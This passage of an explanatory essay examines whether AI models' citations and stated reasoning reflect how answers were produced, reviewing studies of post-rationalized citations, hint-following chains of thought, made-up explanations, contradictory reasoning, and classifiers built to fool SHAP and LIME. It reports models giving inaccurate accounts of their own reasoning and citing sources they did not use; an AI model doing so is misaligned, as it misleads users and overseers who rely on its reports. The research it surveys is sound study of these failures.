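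In most of science, a dispute like this would be about credit alone. But Anthropic also made a claim about what its AI can do, and the evidence for that claim is the history of the discovery. A skeptical biologist can synthesize the DNA, produce the enzymes and find out what they do, but would need the agents' logs, the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents and a record of what went into the model's training to find out how much of the idea was Claude's.

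## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

Readers usually take a footnote in a history book to mean that the cited work supports the sentence and that the historian got the information there. People read an AI assistant's citations the same way. The tenant can check that the statute supports the answer by opening it and looking for "60 days". It is harder to check that the assistant got the figure from the statute, because the assistant may have taken it from parametric memory and cited the statute only because the two matched.

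Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, gave the two ideas separate names. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
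3. The document had a causal influence on the statement.

Every faithful citation is therefore correct, but the reverse is not always true. The third condition resembles the basing relation, which connects a belief to the reasons it is held for, except that it applies to a sentence instead of a belief.

### The capital of Germany

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the search program supplies two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation.

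If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites document 1, the citation is correct and faithful. If the answer came from parametric memory and the model cited document 1 because it agreed with the answer, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A post-rationalized citation can also be incorrect, as when the model cites document 2 only because it contains the word "Berlin". A model might also cite a document that influenced its answer but doesn't contain the statement. That citation reflects the answer's origin but fails the second condition.

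Nobody can tell the faithful answer from the correct but post-rationalized one by reading them, because both are "Berlin" followed by a citation of document 1.

This hardly matters for the capital of Germany, but it might for the tenant. If the assistant answered from memory, it would probably have given her "60 days" even if the legislature had changed the period to 30 days last month, and it might well have cited the statute anyway. Like Lehrer's lawyer, it would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence. She could catch the error by reading the statute, but Wallat and colleagues point out that documents in law and medicine are often too complex for a simple check. A reader who can't judge the document herself relies on the assistant to have used it properly.

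### When the citation enters the answer

What a citation can show about origin depends on when the system adds it.

In some systems, the model writes an answer from parametric memory, and a program then searches for documents that match it. Those documents were not in the model's input when it wrote the answer, so citing them may help a reader check the answer but is not evidence of where it came from.

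Other systems retrieve documents, give them to the model before it answers, and then run a second search for something to cite. The retrieved documents may have shaped the answer, but the second search is independent of the first and can return a document the model never saw. Wallat and colleagues classify both methods as unfaithful by design. That seems slightly too strong for this one, since the second search may happen to find a document that did influence the answer, though the citation would not show that it had.

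In many current systems, the model cites as it writes. It generates the citation marker in the same process as the surrounding words, with the documents in its input, so a document can influence both. Of the three methods, this is the only one in which the citation could record where a statement came from as the model writes it, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Timing also seems to affect correctness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations cover and how often they are correct.

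### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues gave the first demonstration of post-rationalized citations. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to write answers with citations. The questions were real ones that people had asked, and the model received five Wikipedia passages with each. The test went as follows:

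1. The model answers a question and attaches citations to short phrases in its answer, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers copy one of these phrases onto the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. They put the doctored document in the model's input and ask the question again.
4. They check whether the model now cites the doctored document for that phrase.

The planted phrase is only a few word pieces long and comes with no context. A passage about something else that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" does not support the claim that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. If the model cites that passage, it seems to have chosen it by matching words.

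Command R+ cited the doctored document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was a random one, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for some other part of the answer. These percentages cover only the re-runs in which the original phrase appeared again, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

### What happens without the planted words

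A model might have cited the doctored document even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, in which they gave the model the same documents without the planted words, and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(model cites the document | words planted) − P(model cites the document | no words planted)

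Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one case they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

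The control rate must be zero for passages that the retriever returned but the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and Khan and Bhuyan had the model always pick its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. They had to run the control for random passages from other questions, where it produced a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models they tested.

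The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The base model cited the doctored passage somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but without any planting it cited that passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had picked passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for citations of the planted phrase itself, so this problem doesn't explain away their 55%.

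Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates for the study's main measure, planting in a retrieved but uncited passage.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
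| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the base model's citation followed the planted words for between one in eleven and one in seven claims. The rate was far lower on RAGTruth, where the passages come from the web and the answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of those differences is responsible for the lower rate, and they warn against quoting a rate from one set of questions as if it were a fixed property of a model.

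Learning to give correct answers did not make the agents' citations more faithful. This is not very surprising, because the reward ignored citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ from the base model by more than chance would explain. R-Search had higher rates on all four sets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 percentage points.

The experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 percentage points or more. Where the base rate is 14%, training would have had to cut it roughly in half, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The experiment also gave every agent five fixed passages, but the agents had been trained to run their own searches over several rounds and may cite differently when they do so.

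### Why 57% and 14% are not rival estimates

The two studies measured different things. The control does not explain why the rate for relevant but uncited documents was 57% in one and 14% in the other, because it subtracts nothing for these documents.

Wallat and colleagues tested a much larger model, which marked the exact phrase each citation was meant to support. Khan and Bhuyan's model doesn't do this, so they planted the four consecutive words with the most letters. They counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues counted only re-runs in which the original phrase came back. Khan and Bhuyan object to that filter because the chosen words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers when nobody has planted anything. If Wallat and colleagues had counted all 1,344 of their random-document cases, their 116 citations would come to about 9% instead of 12%.

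The number of citations allowed may matter even more. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it can cite the doctored document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan's instructions allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop a good source to cite a bad one. Adding a weak source is an easier and less serious mistake than replacing a good source with a weak one.

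The two studies found similar rates for random documents. Command R+ cited them in 12% of cases, and the base model's attributable rate on NQ, a version of the same question collection, was 10.8%. The large gap appears only for documents that were relevant to begin with.

### Does a moved citation prove that the first one was false?

Khan and Bhuyan take the Joker example to show that the model cited a source it did not use. That is plausible for the second run, because the model had given the same answer before the cartoon summary contained Ledger's name, so it could give it without the summary.

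The citation in the first run could still be faithful. Suppose the model took Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger, then cited whichever passage shared the most words with the sentence. That citation would meet all three conditions for faithfulness, because the conditions concern what caused the statement, not what caused the citation. The planted words would still have changed which passage the model cited in the second run. So the test shows how a model picks its citations more directly than it shows where its answers come from.

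That still weakens citations as evidence of where an answer came from. A pressure gauge whose needle jumps whenever someone taps the glass may have shown the right pressure before the tap, but nobody should rely on it.

Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise a different doubt. Once the researchers have planted the words, the doctored passage does contain the answer's wording, and the model had instructions to answer only from the passages. The cartoon summary mentions the Joker and then ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". One could read this as an unfinished statement of the right answer, in which case a model that cites it is following its instructions, not post-rationalizing. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked a sample of such cases by hand, which would show how often this reading fits.

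The doubt is weaker when the planted phrase is only "Emperor penguin", which asserts nothing, and stronger when the document was already relevant, because a passage about the heights of different penguins might really support the answer once the missing name is added. The random documents therefore give the cleanest evidence of word matching. Their rates are also lower, at 12% for Command R+ and between 2% and 11% for Khan and Bhuyan's base model.

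### Changing the fact instead of the words

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters in the more direct way that McCain's account suggests. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they concluded that the answer came from parametric memory.

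For example, they edited the passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to give the year 1952. The model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the edited passages as support. In another case, the model followed the passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, which is false but faithful to the source.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and within the Qwen family it tended to rise with size. The four larger models gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as for their answers from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used the passage.

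These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved a year by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the smaller change is probably the fairer test. The largest Qwen model's answers often repeated the false number but included an objection, such as that 2029 seemed too late for the last season of *Jersey Shore*. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages.

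Small mistakes in such experiments can change the results substantially. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

That model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passage. So the model usually followed the document when it conflicted with the model's memory, but the experiment doesn't settle which one it uses when the two agree, as in ordinary use. Abbas and colleagues could estimate what a model already knew but not what it used to answer, and they regard that as the main open problem.

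They also tested programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, and found that these did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a post-rationalized citation supports its claim by design. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain this result, because the cited passages in their experiment contradicted the claims. The programs missed plain contradictions, such as a passage that gave the year as 1952 when the claim gave 1977. Better programs would catch those, but no program that checks only for support could detect post-rationalization when the document and the claim agree.

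### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to add a citation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method called activation patching:

1. They ask for the capital of Uganda and supply the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The model tends to add a citation after its answer.
2. They ask the same question with an unrelated document. The model tends to end the sentence without a citation.
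3. They copy the numbers that one component computed in one run into the same place in the other run.
4. They measure whether the model becomes more or less inclined to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, instead of a full stop.

If the copied numbers change how likely the model is to cite, that component plays a part in citing, and many components did. An early layer appeared to detect that the word "Uganda" in the question also occurred in the document, and later layers carried this signal forward to the point where the model produces either the bracket or the full stop. The model's computation at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite by shallow matching of names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

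They could also make the model cite more or less. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with hardly any effect on its answers. Weakening a more strictly selected set of components removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. It would be hard to change the citations so much without changing the answers if the same process produced both.

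This fits the planting results well, since a model that cites by matching names should be easy to fool with planted names. But in the experiment, the document that mentioned Uganda also gave its capital, so the results can't fully separate "this document mentions Uganda" from "this document answers the question". Adding a document about Uganda's climate would have helped separate the two. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the claim that the two processes run in parallel remains a reasonable guess. They also studied only one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

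All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But the planting test doesn't require access to a model's internals, so anyone who can choose which documents a commercial model receives could repeat it on that model.

### How often do cited sources support the claim?

An incorrect citation can't be faithful, so the share of faithful citations can't exceed the share of correct ones. Several audits have estimated the share of correct citations, with different methods and quite different results.

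*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These problems included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link.

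The journalists had asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organizations where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to credit a broadcaster without linking to it. Perplexity sometimes padded its lists of sources. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

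In early 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools an easier task: identifying a news article from an excerpt. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly (Fortune, 2025). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some invented links or pointed to copies of an article on other sites. The Review also describes readers who scan citations for trusted names, often without clicking.

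Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have a different pattern of errors. In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published an audit of 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims they were cited for, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

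These figures may be too harsh. A language model judged the citations, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The researchers' software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a citation meant only for the last sentence could fail several times. Other audits have found better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 100 expert-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the choice of models and of what to count as a cited claim probably explains much of the gap.

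There is less evidence about medical and legal answers. The same paper describes a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity in ten fields, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The scoring rules were strictest for medicine and law because mistakes there could do more damage, not because the systems made them more often. However, the paper's own study of whether cited web addresses exist found that high-stakes fields were the most vulnerable.

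Citations of sources that don't exist are the easiest to expose, since the reader only has to look for the source. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that commercial models invented citations at rates from 11% to 57%. Onweller and colleagues found a far smaller share of dead links in their own audit. One likely reason for the difference is that a model with a search tool can copy an address from its results, while a model without one has to generate the whole reference from what it learned in training.

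Citations can also go wrong when several agents produce a report together. Typically one agent searches, another takes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. The orchestrator may cite a page it has never read, having seen only another agent's note about it. The page then influences the report through the note, and on McCain's account the note would be the basis of the sentence.

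Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing each agent's output with what that agent had received. In the highest-ranked system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that had none. The agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes. Here too, a language model did the classifying, and it agreed with people on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

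Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5%, and the reports were no worse.

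## Is the reasoning a model states the reasoning it used?

The tenant might ask the assistant for an explanation instead of a source. It writes that she has rented her flat for more than a year, that the law requires longer notice for longer tenancies, and that her landlord must therefore give 60 days. She can check each of these statements. But she may also assume they describe how the assistant arrived at "60 days", much as readers assume a citation shows where a statement came from. She can't tell whether they do by reading the explanation.

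An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes this distinction to Agarwal and colleagues. A neat legal argument may be plausible but have had no effect on the answer, while a faithful explanation, such as "60 often follows these words in my training data", might convince nobody.

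### Comparing the explanation with the computation

The most direct test is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part works out that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

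That method does give 95, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but have to learn to do sums internally without such examples.

The researchers first find patterns of internal activity that stand for particular concepts, then trace how these patterns influence one another. They can also change a pattern and see what happens. Claude names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer became Sacramento. McCain's account calls for this kind of intervention, and the result shows that the model used "Texas" as a step.

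Other explanations matched the model's reasoning less well. Claude said it had run a calculation to find the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the stated steps matched the internal ones.

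The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the missing calculation may have happened in the part it didn't capture. In 2025, it also took a few hours of human work to understand how the model processed a few dozen words. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the model's input and observe its output.

### Planting a hint

One such test goes like this:

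1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors another option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer when only the hint has changed, the hint probably caused the switch. Models also sometimes change their answers at random, and repeated runs show how often. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier example questions. Models followed the cues and wrote explanations that never mentioned them.

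Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate that an account is complete.

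Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose parameters are public. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that presented an option as their own earlier answer (35.5%).

The scores also depend on how the reasoning is classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models may therefore mean nothing, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide to dismiss this way.

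A model may mention an influence in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's role in about two thirds of the cases. Many people are in a similar position, because several leading companies show users at most a summary of the model's chain of thought.

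Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, though they still follow some. This improves their answers but leaves researchers fewer cases for checking whether the models disclose that they followed a hint.

### Leaving a cause out or making one up

A model's explanation can be accurate even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to look harder at option B, where it finds a good chemical argument that settles the answer. The explanation omits what drew the model to B, as every explanation omits some causes, but the argument did produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can therefore be faithful without mentioning the hint.

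This is a fair objection to reading "25%" as the share of honest explanations. The omission still matters, because the model would have answered differently without the hint, and a reader deciding whether to rely on the answer would want to know that.

Some explanations are false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, elicited made-up explanations on a large scale by planting a reason in the chain of thought. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, in this case Einstein. The researchers then started the chain of thought with a line saying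 that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans, or, in other runs, a milder line saying that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the models why Einstein was missing.

| Model | Lists that kept the expected item (hateful line) | Explanations that admitted the planted reason (hateful line) | Explanations that admitted the planted reason (mild line) |
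|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other explanations replaced the planted reason with unrelated ones, such as wanting a diversity of fields. One said that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

The percentages are somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every run, including those in which the item was still on the list. Counting only the runs in which the item was missing could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for the mild line from 35% to as much as 63%, but would raise its rate for the hateful line only from 5% to about 7%. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, which may be why the models gave the mild reason so much more often.

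In this experiment the chain of thought was a much better guide than the later explanation. It contained the actual reason Einstein was missing from the list, while the model usually gave a false answer when asked afterwards.

### Contradictory explanations without a hint

Both of these experiments involve tampering, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It answered no, on the grounds that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. Then they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model often answered no again, this time on the grounds that the two places are on different continents and "south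 of" is not meaningful at such a distance. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

Someone who saw only one of the two explanations might accept it. Together they suggest that the model was biased toward answering no and produced an argument to fit.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions and 15 models. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to questions of that type generally leaned towards yes or no. They flagged 13.49% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. With a much larger budget, the Claude model did slightly worse because it sometimes made up reasons on questions it had previously declined to answer.

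In some of these cases, rewording the question may have changed which facts the model recalled, and each chain of thought may faithfully reflect those facts. This could explain many of the flagged pairs, since for a typical model about half involved different facts but no change of argument. It can't explain the roughly 18% in which the model used the same facts but argued differently. Measurements of the models' internal states also showed part of the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

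A low score does not show that a model's reasoning is faithful. The test detects bias only when it leads to contradictory answers, and would miss a model that settled on the right answer both times and made up its reasons afterwards. The models tested are also from 2024 and 2025.

### Good reasons that did not produce the answer

Someone might object that if the assistant's reasons are good, it doesn't matter whether it used them to reach its answer. The tenant could check the reasons themselves, as with a formal proof.

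This works only if the stated reasons are good, and fluent writing can make bad ones hard to notice. Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1, tried one unsuccessful set of numbers for n = 2, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The final answer, n = 1, was right, but the model had not carried out that examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it labelled the step invalid.

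A mathematician can catch that, but a reader who can't is like someone relying on Lehrer's lawyer. Even true reasons can mislead her if the model has left out every reason against its claim. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Researchers can also test whether a model used its written reasoning by altering the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the words with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the reasoning. The results varied widely across tasks. Reliance on the reasoning rose with model size up to about 13 billion parameters and then fell, although *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness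 as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this finding came from a single family of models. The fall may have occurred because larger models can do more without writing anything down.

Newer reasoning models write far more, and much of it comes after they have settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) estimated a model's likely answer after each step of its reasoning. The model typically went through several guesses and then moved sharply to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning once the answer was stable shortened it by up to 55% and hardly affected performance.

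The later steps may be genuine reasoning even if they don't change the answer. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake also keeps the same answer, but the check would have mattered if there had been a mistake.

Defenders of chains of thought reply that the easy cases are unrepresentative, and that on hard tasks a model needs its written steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters:

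1. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.
2. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer with great confidence.
3. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.
4. They checked whether it followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Errors that carried through |
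|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In the school problems, the model usually continued with the right numbers despite the altered ones. The kind of error might have explained the difference, because these problems had altered numbers and the other questions had altered wording, so Jia and Mu also tried the opposite combinations. Altered wording led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases in the school problems, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases in a harder arithmetic task. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

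This supports the reply, but a model may also follow a planted error because it doesn't know the right answer. Among the MMLU subjects, the model followed planted errors least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%). Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so in that subject the model may have just believed a confident assertion. The test can also err in the other direction, because a model that notices and corrects a planted mistake has used the text even though its answer stays the same.

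Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared activation patching, the method van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, with editing the text. Their puzzles were chains of facts about made-up words, in which each answer led to the next question, and the model had to write down every link. They then ran a version of the puzzle in which one link had a different answer, copied the internal activity from that step into the original run, and left the written words alone. If the model was using that step, its final answer should have changed to the one the new link implied.

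Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested whether the final answers of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, depended on its written reasoning steps. When they copied internal activity into the position of a step, the answer changed for 76.9% of steps, compared with only 11.3% when they copied the activity into a random position. Editing the written step changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing makes reasoning look more faithful than it is, particularly on the easiest puzzles, where the gap between the two methods was about 20 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the internal method, however, because using it to change the original fact in the question, on which the answer certainly depended, changed the final answer only 83% of the time.

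For their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that affected the answer fell from 68% in puzzles with two links to 30% in puzzles with six, so written steps don't always matter more on harder tasks. Perhaps a model relies on its steps most when a task is too hard to do without them but still easy enough for it to work through. Both experiments used small models, so they don't show where that range lies for the best current ones.

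### Explaining a classifier's decision

Some AI systems produce no written reasoning. Suppose the tenant applies for a new flat, and the letting agency uses a program that scores applicants based on a form and rejects those with low scores. A program that sorts cases into categories is called a classifier.

Feature-importance methods divide the credit for a score among the answers on the form. One of the best known, SHAP, uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings. Suppose the average applicant scores 50 and the tenant scores 20. The program would score her at 40 given only her income, and at 45 given only her record of late rent. If we start with income, it lowers the score by 10 points and late rent then lowers it by another 20. If we start with late rent, it lowers the score by 5 points and income then lowers it by another 25. SHAP averages each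 answer's effect over both orders, which gives −17.5 for income and −12.5 for late rent. These add up to the full drop of 30 points.

But the program can't score half a form, so the method has to fill in the missing answers, often from other applicants' forms. Different ways of doing this give different results, and some create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, use. The explanations then tended to point to harmless features.

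A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led a program to a different decision, such as "We would have accepted you if your income had been $4,000 higher." Anyone who can run the program can check this by changing the income figure. The explanation describes only how the program responds to a rental application, not what makes people pay their rent.

There are usually many such changes, and someone has to choose which to report. The agency could tell the tenant about her income without mentioning that a different previous address would also have got her accepted. Its explanation would be true, but it would leave out something she might have wanted to challenge.

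### Predicting what the model would do

Counterfactuals can also test explanations of a language model's behavior, because a correct explanation should help someone predict how that behavior will change when the prompt does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd model behavior in response to real users' requests and uses counterfactuals to investigate it.

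In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short piece of code. The function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9. The investigating system hypothesized that the input names "max" and "min" had caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the number of wrong answers from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. This is good evidence about what caused the error, and it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

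The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI model predict the results of such experiments. With each of the three tools they tried, the second model predicted no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools often picked up the relevant detail and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. This is consistent with the work on addition, because Anthropic's researchers had changed the model's activity as well as read it, while these tools could only read it.

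Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. The models improved a lot, reaching about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. To test whether the models were using special knowledge of their own workings, the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. These models therefore had no advantage in explaining themselves, though earlier studies had reached conflicting results and larger models might do better.

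In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what it went on to do. This helps someone supervising an agent anticipate its next step, but it doesn't tell the tenant whether the reasoning mentions everything that shaped an answer. Anthropic also reported some concerning signs related to the model's awareness of being tested, which makes it harder to be sure the model behaves the same way in ordinary use.

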